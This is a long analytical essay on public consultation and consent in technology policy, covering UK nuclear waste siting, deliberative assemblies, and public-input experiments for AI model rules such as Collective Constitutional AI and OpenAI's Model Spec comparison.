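Two former members of CoRWM, David Ball and Keith Baverstock, wrote in NEI Magazine that colleagues had twice refused in 2004 to discuss a strategy for using science, and that one had wanted experts "on tap not on top". Ball and Baverstock were in open dispute with the committee, but CoRWM's own evaluator also thought the lack of a science strategy before January 2005 had caused avoidable damage to the committee's credibility.

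While specialists were scoring the options, the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, urged CoRWM in *The long-term management of radioactive waste* (2006) to get stronger scientific input and to let scientific organisations help weight the criteria. Two months later the Royal Society (2006) reviewed the scores and found most of them reasonable, but it complained that five weeks was too short to comment on a 187-page report. Workshops had assumed different numbers of boreholes, 41 in one and 25 to 34 in another. Where the specialists gave a range instead of one score, readers often could not tell whether the science was uncertain or the specialists disagreed. Geological disposal scored very low on one measure of short-term safety because of the road miles needed to deliver materials, but a casual reader might think the score meant that burying waste was dangerous.

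CoRWM accepted that it had not fully explained the role of science in its early stages. It set up a group to check the quality of its technical work, and the environment department's chief scientific adviser appointed a panel to watch over it. CoRWM also invited comments on the specialists' scores and used suggested corrections in its tests of the model.

The delay probably did not change the main result, since the Lords committee had already recommended underground disposal in 1999. The Royal Society's request for a share in the weighting is less convincing than its other points, because a geologist has no special authority on how much cost to leave to future generations. But anyone who sets weights needs to know what the scores mean, as the road miles show, so a scientist should be present to explain them.

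### The recommendations of July 2006

CoRWM made 15 recommendations and asked the government to treat them as a package. It called geological disposal the best available approach "within the present state of knowledge". Because a repository would take decades to build and might never open, it wanted more research and secure interim storage that could cope with delay or failure. It also recommended consent-based siting, with money and other support for communities that volunteered. Elected bodies would approve the key decisions. CoRWM took no position on new nuclear stations and wanted a separate public process for any waste they produced.

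Even this careful committee left some disagreement out of its summary. It wrote in the overview of its report that nearly all respondents had supported the draft recommendations. Ninety pages later, it explained that environmental groups liked many parts of the package but mostly opposed geological disposal itself, which Greenpeace (2006) called "deep dumping". Both statements can be true because environmental groups were a small share of respondents. But a minister who read only the overview would not have learned that organisations which had fought earlier schemes still objected to the central proposal.

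The government accepted most of the package. But according to NEI Magazine, it set up an advisory committee instead of the independent overseer CoRWM had asked for.

### Agreement across groups

CoRWM took more than two and a half years and had a budget of over £5 million. Organisers of consultations on AI have looked for faster methods, and several have used Polis, a free online tool best known for its use in Taiwan. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to one another, which removes most of the incentive to quarrel. The software then sorts people with similar voting patterns into a few opinion groups, without needing data on their age, party or income.

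An organiser could simply rank the statements by total agreement, but the largest group would then decide everything. Polis offers an alternative, the group-aware consensus score. For each group, the software works out a smoothed agreement rate:

(number who agreed + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

The method calculates a smoothed agreement rate for each group, then multiplies the rates together. The smoothing stops a handful of votes from counting too heavily. If only one member of a group has seen a statement and agrees with it, the rate is 2/3 rather than 100%. Because the rates are multiplied, a statement needs support in every group to do well.

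In another invented example, 100 people vote on two statements about AI, and the software sorts them into a group of 80 and a group of 20.

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Total agreement | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training larger models | 78 of 80 agree | 4 of 20 agree | 82% | 79/82 × 5/22 = 0.22 |
| Test larger models independently | 56 of 80 agree | 14 of 20 agree | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

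More people want to stop, but the call for testing scores more than twice as high. This result makes sense if the aim is to find rules that both groups can accept, but not if the aim is to learn what most people want, because 20 people have in effect blocked a proposal with 82% support. The score also favours vague statements, which give nobody a reason to object. A proposal to pause AI would probably divide people more than a call for "safety" and so would rank lower, however many people supported it.

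Scores from different consultations are hard to compare because they depend on the number of groups. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four.

### A constitution for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and compares its own answers using a written list of principles, the "constitution". Company staff had written the original constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) made a second one from the public's views and trained a model on it.

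Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The researchers moderated the statements, selected those with enough agreement across the two opinion groups that Polis found, and merged similar ones by hand. They also reworded the statements to suit the training method, changing "The AI should" to "Choose the response that". Two of the four people who did this rewording were from Anthropic, the company the public was instructing.

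About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. It left out statements that divided the two groups of participants, including one that put the common good ahead of individual preferences and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution therefore gave no guidance on how to weigh individual liberty against the common good, a question on which Americans disagree, and the model's answers on it would depend on its other training.

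The researchers compared the public's model with one trained on Anthropic's own list. The two did equally well in tests of language understanding and mathematics, and users found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in nine categories, such as age and disability, and the political opinions reflected in the two models' answers were similar. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study of how developers give models their values, treats this performance as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The group-aware score removes part of that problem, since a statement also needed support from the smaller group, but it does not protect people who are a minority within both groups.

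Good test results show that public input need not make a model worse, but they do not establish that the model did what the public asked. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such constitutions, pointed out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows individual principles in its constitution.

### OpenAI checks its rules

In August 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec, the existing rulebook for how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that participants saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave their reasons, all without reading the rulebook. A model OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same answers according to the rulebook.

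The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in those disagreements. A model proposed new wording and checked whether it brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the replies and drafted proposals. The researcher was slower than the model but caught things it missed, such as the importance participants would attach to indirect signs that a user was suicidal.

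OpenAI adopted some proposals for its next version of the Spec, postponed others, and rejected the rest as impractical or wrong in principle. Some proposals only clarified what the Spec already meant, while others would have changed a principle. The company warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as a more permissive rule enabling large-scale political manipulation.

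This was consultation in IAP2's sense, because OpenAI asked for feedback and kept the decision. The 80% figure should be read with some caution, since it measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that leaves a lot open, and OpenAI says another model might read it differently. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it never showed participants the final proposals to check that they matched what people had meant. It did publish the replies, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

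### When a language model writes the summary

A summary can keep the reasons that votes and rankings lose, and language models write summaries quickly. The best-known attempt to use them this way is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose one statement, the members criticise that statement, and the system drafts again.

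More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Opinions within groups also moved closer together. Critics in the minority influenced the revised statements more than their share of the group would suggest. But 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. People may also like a statement because it reads well. If a group argues about whether to halt AI development and then endorses a paragraph about "responsible progress", its members may have found common ground, or they may just have stopped addressing their disagreement.

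In a later test, however, language models tended to under-represent minority positions when summarising people's opinions. In 2025 Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected 3,000 people's opinions on ten questions and recruited 4,500 others to judge summaries of them. They used these judgements to train an automatic grader, which they applied to summaries by 18 language models. Unlike the Habermas Machine's drafts, these summaries did not go back to the participants for criticism. Governments usually skip that step too when they use a model to summarise 10,000 comments.

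### Whose values are in the summary?

A language model learns from its developer what a good answer looks like, and this may affect what it treats as important, reasonable or off-topic. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its study. It told the ranker simply to apply the Spec, but earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker interpreted it. In the *DOCKET* study, models that wrote public comments mostly repeated the arguments of government bodies and businesses. They might favour the same arguments when summarising comments.

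The concern is greatest when the public is asked about pausing AI development. The developer of the summarising model would have a direct financial interest in the answer. Even if the developer didn't bias the model, it might soften "stop" into "proceed with caution" because its training favoured moderate language. Human officials also have interests and habits, as CoRWM's overview shows. But 80 officials would make different mistakes, while a ministry that gives every comment to the same model repeats the same bias thousands of times.

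Running the comments through several models is an easy check, which OpenAI recommends for its own ranker. It works less well if the models share a bias, as the four that Canada's ministry used may have. A stronger check is to send the draft summary back to participants and ask whether it represents them. Organisers can also use CoRWM's method of changing the assumptions to see whether the finding holds, for instance by telling the model to give more space to minority views.

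Having people read some of the comments also helps. If a consultation receives 10,000 comments, a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share who want a halt to within about five percentage points. Two people could read the sample in a few days. If 15% of the sample asked for a halt and the model's summary doesn't mention one, the ministry should not publish the summary.

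## How often decision-makers follow the advice and what that does to trust

A ministry with an accurate summary of public opinion still has to decide what to do about it, and it has usually promised very little. In many open consultations, the authority promises only to read the responses.

The OECD recommends a stronger commitment, in which authorities publicly promise to respond to recommendations or act on them, and report regularly on progress. The Netherlands made such a commitment to its first national climate assembly, whose 175 members finished their work in September 2025. According to *Your voice has been heard*, the government agreed to state which recommendations it would and would not adopt, and why. Parliament would then debate the advice and the reply. The members stay together for another year to follow what happens to the recommendations, with a final meeting due by December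 2026.

German-speaking East Belgium has a permanent citizens' council that chooses topics for panels selected by lottery, and the regional parliament has to discuss the panels' recommendations. *Deliberative democracy in action* (Milne, 2026) credits this model with limits on smartphones in schools and better access to affordable housing. Milne works for Carnegie UK, which promotes such methods, and many places without a citizens' council have also restricted smartphones in schools.

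An authority that must reply to proposals can still reject all of them, as long as it gives reasons. A leader can also promise to put the proposals to parliament or to a referendum, as France's president did in 2019. That guarantees the proposals a hearing, but legislators or voters can still reject them because they aren't bound by the leader's promise. A binding verdict, which South Korea's government accepted for its two reactors, is the least common arrangement.

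### Counting the proposals that governments adopt

Authorities carried out all the recommendations in 36% of the 55 deliberative exercises for which the OECD's 2020 study had data. They carried out more than half of the recommendations in another 40%, and none in 11%.

But the study had no such data for the other 234 exercises in its collection, and authorities that have done what their citizens asked have more reason to publicise it. The OECD also left out the least promising cases, because, as Chwalisz explains, an exercise qualified only if decision-makers had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them.

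*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reduced this bias by sampling exercises first and then finding out what had happened to individual proposals. The 39 exercises, which Spanish local councils ran between 2007 and 2011, were advisory councils, strategic plans and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of the council's money. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each exercise and interviewed officials, politicians and participants. Of the 555 proposals with reliable information, councils had fully carried out 36%, changed or only partly carried out about 32%, and rejected or abandoned the rest.

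The type of proposal made a large difference to the outcome. Font and colleagues estimated the chance of each outcome when one feature of a proposal changed and the others stayed the same.

| Proposal | Rejected | Changed or partly carried out | Fully carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both back it | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| Only one of them does, or neither | 50% | 33% | 17% |
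| Low cost | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Fits the council's existing practice | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Challenges existing practice | 40% | 34% | 26% |

A proposal can have several of these handicaps at once. By the model's estimates, the odds of full adoption are about 50 times higher for a cheap, conventional proposal with official backing than for an expensive, challenging one without it. If the first has a 70% chance of full adoption, the second has about a 4% chance. A pause in frontier AI training would probably have all three handicaps in a country that hosts a leading developer.

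Most of the Spanish proposals were modest. One strategic plan asked for a walking trail from the town's castle and an incubator for small companies. Font and colleagues think councils would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals even if nobody had asked the public. The true adoption rate may be lower than 36%, because some badly run exercises left no record and council staff supplied much of the information. Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does (2023), in *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations*, argue that the wider literature favors success stories partly because many of its scholars are also advocates.

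The design of a consultation seems to affect how often councils follow the advice. Councils fully carried out about half of the proposals from participatory budgets, compared with 30% from other formats. In a participatory budget, the council has normally set the money aside before residents start talking, and residents often help to oversee the spending. Exercises with facilitators, outside consultants and good information also did better than those with none of these, though that may be because councils that pay for a good process already intend to listen.

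### What would have happened anyway

In *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, Pfeffer et al. (2026) tried to estimate what governments would have done on climate policy if six assemblies had never met. They examined 488 recommendations from the assemblies, in France, Germany, Austria, Scotland, Berlin and the UK as a whole. They based their judgments on more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys, some with officials who had helped to write the policies.

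About a third of the French recommendations made a difference. Two of the other assemblies had minimal impact and three had none. About two-thirds of the recommendations went further than existing policy. The government ignored or rejected about 60% of the recommendations that made no difference. The rest added little to what it was already doing or planning, so many of them could be counted as successes in a simple tally.

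CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, also finds that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence. It suggests that policy processes do not easily incorporate their recommendations.

The recommendations that did have an effect mostly added something to an existing plan or sped it up. A few introduced new ideas or broke a deadlock, for instance between ministries. Pfeffer and colleagues found no evidence that any recommendation stopped a government's plan or fundamentally changed its position. Governments usually ask climate assemblies what to do, so these assemblies may have rarely asked them to stop something. Still, a recommendation to pause AI in a country whose government supports its development would need to have an effect that the study didn't find for any of the 488 recommendations.

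### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French assembly after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. Its 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find fair ways of cutting French emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations. Lawyers helped the members write proposals that parliament could adopt with little rewording.

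The members made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends, and accepted the other 146. Ministries and parliament then weakened many of these. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever the train took under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In early 2021, the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

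People still disagree about how many of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate's proposals France adopted. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% as adopted unchanged, while ministers claimed a majority. With four more years of policy to examine, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the proposals as written and another 51% in a modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed proposals.

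These counts conflict less than they seem to, because the same flight ban can be counted as an adopted proposal or as a broken promise. Neither count measures influence. If France adopted 71% of the proposals in some form but only about a third of all the proposals made a difference, the Convention probably caused about half of the adoptions that people credit to it. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different methods.

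Even so, the French assembly had far more impact than the other five. Pfeffer attributes this mainly to Macron, who gave the assembly an unusually strong mandate and told his government to draft laws from its proposals. His promise also attracted journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians, who complained loudly whenever he seemed to be breaking it. Six cases are too few to show how much the promise itself contributed, because a president who makes one probably already wants some of the advice.

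### The request to pause 5G

The 146 proposals that Macron had accepted included a moratorium on 5G mobile networks. The members wanted France to wait until the technology's effects on health and the climate had been assessed. In September 2020, Macron told a gathering of technology entrepreneurs that France would go ahead with 5G, and said he did not believe the "Amish model" would solve today's environmental problems. The government began auctioning the frequencies two weeks later and raised about €2.8 billion.

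France's health and safety agency published its assessment the following April and judged new health risks unlikely on the available evidence. Operators had already been selling 5G for several months. Macron's supporters could reasonably say that he had been right about health, but he did not know that when he refused to wait. If the members' moratorium had depended only on the health assessment, it would have lasted about seven months.

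The request for a 5G moratorium was harder to compromise on than most of the others. Parliament could shorten the list of banned flights and still claim to have adopted the idea, and a home insulation subsidy is useful even if it arrives two years late. But a moratorium has to begin before the activity it is meant to prevent, so the government could defeat the request just by keeping to its 5G timetable, even without winning the argument. Developers training a new AI model would have the same advantage over an assembly that took nine months to recommend a pause.

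### Two British decisions on genetics

In two British cases, the government went ahead even though most written responses to a consultation were hostile. The first case was mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment for women who risk passing on a serious disease through their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Doctors combine the parents' genetic material with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, so the child inherits a small amount of DNA from a third person.

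The fertility regulator consulted the public in 2012 through workshops, a survey of about 1,000 people, open meetings and an online questionnaire. It reported general support for the treatment, as long as it was safe enough and properly regulated. The questionnaire, which anyone could answer, drew more opposition than the workshops or the survey.

The health department consulted again in 2014, on draft regulations, and most of the roughly 1,850 responses opposed them. Ministers had already decided in principle to proceed. In February 2015, the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 in a free vote.

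Officials do not always take public workshops so seriously. Sciencewise, a government programme that supports public dialogue on science policy, contributed to the mitochondrial work. Pallett (2019), in *The new evidence-based policy*, studied the programme during 2013 and found that policymakers frequently dismissed the results of its dialogues on methodological grounds. They preferred numbers, whereas a workshop provides a few dozen people's reasons. In the mitochondrial case, ministers also had survey figures and several scientific reviews, so it is unclear how much the workshops reassured them, if at all.

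The second case was gene editing. In early 2021, the environment department asked whether plants and animals should still count as genetically modified if traditional breeding could have produced the same changes. Nearly nine in ten individual respondents wanted to keep the existing rules, as did most businesses, while universities and public bodies tended to oppose keeping them. The government sided with the universities and public bodies. It relaxed the rules for field trials in 2022, and a more permissive law for England followed in 2023.

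Jack Stilgoe, who had reviewed Britain's public dialogues on GM crops for Sciencewise in 2011, had expected this. When the consultation opened, the department's chief scientist was calling for a new public debate, and Stilgoe said he suspected the chief scientist mainly wanted "a different answer from the one they got last time". Stilgoe's review had found that people worried about safety, but also about who owned the technology and who would benefit, which more precise editing does not settle.

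Ministers could fairly discount the hostile majorities because the respondents had selected themselves. But a government that uses this argument should also apply it to friendly responses, and should use a better method to find out what the public thinks. The survey and workshops partly did this in the mitochondrial case. In the gene-editing case, the government relied more on scientific advice and its own judgement. It was entitled to do so, but it could not claim that the consultation supported its decision.

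### The farmers' jury in Mali

In January 2006, the regional government of Sikasso, in the cotton-growing south of Mali, convened 45 farmers for five days to consider GM cotton. Malian researchers and the American aid agency USAID had proposed developing and selling cotton that produces its own insecticide. Supporters expected it to raise yields and reduce spraying. Opponents worried about cooking oil, which in Mali came mostly from cotton plants. The farmers questioned specialists from several continents, with independent observers present, and rejected the technology. The national government did not introduce it.

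Pimbert and Barry (2021) call this jury one of the very few mini-publics in the world to have directly influenced policy, in *Let the people decide*. They helped to organise it and have long supported peasant movements, so their account warrants some caution.

Neighbouring Burkina Faso signed a contract with the seed company Monsanto in 2003, passed a biosafety law in 2006 and allowed commercial planting of GM cotton in 2008. By 2010 about 80,000 of its farmers were growing it, though the country later gave it up because of the quality of the fibre. Mali had no biosafety law until 2008 and its state cotton company was losing money, so its government may already have been hesitating. The jury could still have been decisive, but the comparison does not show that Mali would have allowed GM cotton without it.

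The Malian government could also follow the advice with little immediate disruption. Nobody was growing GM cotton commercially yet, so there was no domestic industry to shut down, and the state company controlled the main stages of the cotton trade, so farmers were unlikely to plant the seed regardless. Macron, by contrast, would have had to postpone an auction that telephone companies were already preparing for. A government considering a pause on AI would be closer to Macron's position, because companies have already spent heavily on chips and data centres.

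### Whether outsiders notice, and whether they mind

Authorities often hope that people who took no part in a consultation will accept the decision more readily because ordinary citizens had a say. That can happen only if those people know about the consultation. Ireland's assembly on abortion had extensive television coverage, and 66% of voters in an exit poll at the 2018 referendum had heard of it. Most national climate assemblies have attracted much less attention, though France's was an exception.

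For *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere ran an online experiment in which 3,102 people in Belgium read about different ways of reaching a decision. Compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, a mini-public tended to increase political support if the government adopted all of its recommendations and reduce it if the government adopted none. Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova also found in an experiment that a mini-public can make a decision seem more legitimate to outsiders. Pfeffer cites later research in which trust in the political system rose when politicians honoured the recommendations and fell when they did not.

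A mini-public's approval has less effect on people's views of the policy itself. Pfeffer and two colleagues asked Americans and Germans about a carbon tax. Some respondents saw only the facts about the tax, while others also saw an endorsement, either with no source or from a citizens' assembly, a government, environmental groups or scientists. When the tax would cost a household about $50 a month, an endorsement from any source increased support. Scientists had the largest effect, and the assembly did no better than the government or the environmental groups. When the tax would redistribute money from richer to poorer households, endorsements increased both support and opposition, which cancelled out on average.

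Five further experiments tested whether a messenger became more persuasive when people learned more about it, for example that a range of scientists had informed the assembly. The effects were at most 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 56th. An assembly on AI would therefore be unlikely to win over many opponents of a pause just by recommending one.

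Respondents in such experiments react within minutes to a short description, without ministers or newspapers telling them how to interpret it. In France, much of what the public heard was that the government was breaking its promise. That criticism pressured ministers to adopt more of the proposals, but it also persuaded many people that the Convention had failed. Of the six assemblies, France's had by far the most influence and produced by far the most public discontent. Pfeffer cautions that France's confrontational politics may make it an outlier. A weaker promise would probably have caused less disappointment but also put less pressure on ministers to act.

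### What AI companies have promised

No AI company has promised to act on public recommendations "without filter". In May 2023, OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme of $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions. It selected ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Some tested online discussions moderated by an AI system, and others tried to turn people's judgements about particular cases into general rules.

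In January 2024, OpenAI said it would form a team to collect public input and build it into its models. Its comparison of the Model Spec with public preferences followed in August 2025 and led to some changes. The programme produced prototypes first and had a modest influence later, on questions that OpenAI had chosen.

Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support", and urges the company to finish what it started. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. That standard is a little harsh for ten research grants, which paid for prototypes. But three years later, OpenAI has not used any of the prototypes to let the public make a decision.

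Anthropic went further in 2023, when it trained a model on principles drawn from the public, but it has not made this its normal practice. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with contributions from the model and a few outside experts. The company has also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for, but the interviews gave them no formal say over Claude's rules.

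Governments have promised little more on AI, and some have not explained what they did with the comments they received. British ministers had one of the firmer obligations. The law required them to report on all four options for copyright, but it did not require them to adopt any.

A company can keep or break a promise to the public more easily than a government can. OpenAI can change its rulebook without a parliament's approval or an election. Greenpeace could go to court when Britain's government broke its promise to consult on nuclear power, but people who join a company's forum would usually have no such legal claim, and they cannot vote out its directors.

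Landemore wants AI companies to consult hundreds of millions of users at once, asking, among other things, what AI should never be allowed to do. Slower deliberation and national assemblies would follow. She wants governments to contribute public money and commit to acting on the results of the later stages. The final document would still have no legal force, and she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades. The Belgian experiment suggests that if most people said to stop building more powerful models and the companies carried on, they might lose more trust than if they had never asked.

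## Nuclear waste sites and data centres where local people can refuse

Most people who take part in a consultation can only advise, but consent-based siting lets a community refuse a facility on its own land. Waste agencies in several countries adopted it after residents defeated sites that officials had chosen without asking them. Data centres, where companies train and run their models, are the one physical part of AI that a town can refuse in a similar way.

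### How a community agrees in stages

England's current policy on siting a deep repository for radioactive waste dates from December 2018. Residents learn about the project over several years before a final test of opinion, and their council may leave at any point before that test. Nuclear Waste Services (NWS), the state-owned body looking for a site, describes the early stages in *NWS Decision to Withdraw from Allerdale*.

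1. Volunteering: a council, company or landowner approaches NWS, which makes a first assessment of safety and security, effects on the community, the environment, engineering, transport and value for money.
2. Working group: a small group gathers information, draws the boundary of a search area and looks for members for a longer-lasting body. In Allerdale, in north-west England, the borough council, NWS and a private company formed it.
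3. Community partnership: NWS, at least one local authority and local people discuss the project while NWS studies the area.
4. Payments: the area can receive up to £1 million a year for local projects, and up to £2.5 million a year once deep drilling begins.
5. Investigation: NWS drills boreholes to find out whether the rock is good enough.
6. Test of public support: the people who would live with the repository say whether they are willing to host it.
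7. Licence: the nuclear and environmental regulators decide whether the design is safe, and the project needs planning consent like any other.

NWS can also withdraw, either for technical reasons or to spend its money on another area.

The community can withdraw only until the test is held. According to the South Copeland GDF Community Partnership, one of the groups still taking part, reaching the test and getting the permits could take 10 to 15 years, and filling and closing the repository will run into the next century. Residents who agree are therefore also committing people not yet born. The test could be a referendum, a consultation or a poll, and an open consultation could produce a different result from a poll of the same area, as happened with GM food in 2003.

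### Cumbria's county council says no

Britain first tried this approach in June 2008, when the government invited councils to come forward, two years after CoRWM recommended deep disposal with the agreement of a willing community. Only three did: the borough councils of Copeland and Allerdale in west Cumbria, and Cumbria County Council, which covered both boroughs. Copeland contains the Sellafield nuclear site, which already held most of the country's dangerous waste. West Cumbria MRWS Partnership's *Final Report*, the product of more than three years of joint work by the councils and local organisations, reported waste in surface stores at 36 sites around the UK.

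In a 2012 telephone poll by Ipsos MORI, 68% of Copeland's residents wanted to continue to the next stage of the search for a nuclear waste site, as did 51% in Allerdale and 53% in Cumbria as a whole. On 30 January 2013 Copeland's executive voted six to one to continue, but the county's cabinet voted seven to three against. Ministers had promised to go ahead only if both levels of local government agreed, so the search in west Cumbria stopped.

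The county's leaders doubted that the rock was suitable and worried about the reputation of the Lake District, which depends on tourism. They also objected that the right to withdraw was only government policy, which a later minister could change. On Lib Dem Voice, a party website, a west Cumbrian pointed out that the vote left the energy secretary with an urgent problem, because buildings at Sellafield full of highly toxic waste were decaying.

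The two councils disagreed partly because they represented different communities. Copeland had about 70,000 residents, many of whom depended on the nuclear industry for their income. The county had about 500,000, most of whom could expect some of the traffic and bad publicity but few of the jobs. A small host area is usually easier to persuade because the benefits are concentrated there. If only that area has to consent, it can agree to a repository its neighbours object to, but extending the decision to a much wider area allows people who would hardly notice the repository to block it.

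The government relaunched the search in 2018 and allowed any interested party, not only a council, to start discussions. In April 2023 a reorganisation abolished Cumbria County Council, which had said no in 2013, and a new authority, Cumberland Council, took over in the west. The right to withdraw still rests on policy.

### Should the rock or the residents come first?

Critics of the British approach think the government should first find the most suitable rock in the country and then negotiate with the people who live above it. A repository has to contain waste for many thousands of years, but a council's consent may not last beyond the next election. An agency that considers only volunteers has to choose from the rock under a handful of places, which may be the ones that most need the money. David Smythe, a retired professor of geophysics, argued before the 2013 vote that west Cumbria's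 rock was too complicated and that its hills would drive water through it. Ministers had blocked the underground laboratory near Sellafield in 1997 partly on scientific grounds.

Supporters of asking communities first reply that Britain tried choosing sites first and failed. In the 1980s Nirex, the industry's waste company, drew up a list of 537 possible sites and narrowed it in secret. The government did not publish the list until 2005. Residents at four places in eastern England protested against plans for shallower burial, and ministers dropped all four shortly before the 1987 election. A community told that it has the best rock in Britain is also likely to conclude that its consent is a formality. A repository needs only rock that is good enough in combination with engineered barriers, and ranking the whole country would require drilling expensive boreholes everywhere.

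Allerdale's experience gives some support to each side. A government survey of existing geological knowledge had found three rock types there with potential, and the working group began in January 2021. NWS then bought data from old oil and gas exploration off the coast and analysed it with modern methods. The most promising mudstone was thick enough only in a strip about 12 kilometres long and 1.5 kilometres wide, between a major fault and Scottish waters. NWS concluded that there was probably too little of it and that the case for long-term safety would be harder to make. It withdrew in September 2023, although many other factors it had studied looked positive.

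So consent did not override geology, as critics had feared it would. But the data that ruled Allerdale out already existed when the talks began. If NWS had analysed it first, local people could have avoided more than two and a half years of meetings about an unsuitable site. The check before the 2013 vote was also rough. *Sub surface unsuitability screening* describes it as an "initial 'first cut'" to remove obviously unsuitable rock. It would probably be sensible to do the cheap geological checks before approaching anyone, and the expensive drilling only after a community has agreed to it.

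Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, carried out desk studies in eight municipalities in the 1990s. Voters in two northern ones, Storuman and Malå, rejected further work in referendums, and SKB left. It later drilled in two willing municipalities, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, and in 2009 chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, mainly because the rock was drier. SKB could choose on safety because it had two willing hosts, whereas an agency with only one has to work with the conditions it finds there.

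### Lincolnshire leaves and west Cumbria waits

By early 2025 Britain had three candidate areas for a nuclear waste site: Mid Copeland and South Copeland in Cumbria, and Theddlethorpe on the Lincolnshire coast. A fourth, South Holderness in Yorkshire, had joined the process in January 2024 and left the following month.

World Nuclear News' *Lincolnshire withdraws from UK repository siting process* reports that the Theddlethorpe partnership had existed since June 2022 and that Nuclear Waste Services (NWS) had given local projects over £2 million. In January 2025 NWS moved its proposed surface works from a disused gas terminal to farmland, and local opposition grew. Reform UK won control of the county council in May. On 3 June the new executive voted to leave the partnership, and NWS began closing it. The council's leader had called membership of the partnership a "nuclear nightmare", according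 to The Chemical Engineer's *Sellafield failing to address 'intolerable risks', damning parliamentary report warns*.

Lincolnshire never held a test of public support, so nobody knows what most residents wanted. The executive had a recent mandate, but from an election about many other subjects. A search that lasts 10 to 15 years will span three or four council elections, and a new majority could end it after any of them. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to build a repository, but it is also why residents can believe they are free to leave. NWS did not contest the decision, and the area had already received its grants.

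Only west Cumbria now remains. NWS decided which community or communities should proceed to deep drilling and sent its recommendation to the government (Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*, 2026). It did so in May, according to *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026), a BBC report from 24 November. By then, the recommendation was still unpublished and the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, had not made a decision, though local politicians had expected one before the summer. David Moore, a councillor whose ward includes Sellafield, feared that the community would "get frustrated and walk away from the process".

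The project is estimated to cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices, and the first waste might arrive in the 2050s. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found that the opening date had slipped from 2040 to the late 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *UK parliament committee calls for speedier Sellafield clean-up*. Because of the delay, Sellafield may need extra surface stores at up to £760 million each (Construction Enquirer's *MPs back Sellafield delivery shake-up but costs spiralling to £136bn*). The government's infrastructure authority has rated the project red, which means it cannot succeed as currently structured, according to International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UK calls the plan to build nuclear waste storage facility "unachievable"* (2025).

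Local vetoes account for only part of the delay. After Cumbria refused, the government took more than five years to relaunch the search. The nuclear regulator, in a report that Cooper cites, attributes the recent slowdown to government spending decisions. The volunteers have been waiting for the minister since May.

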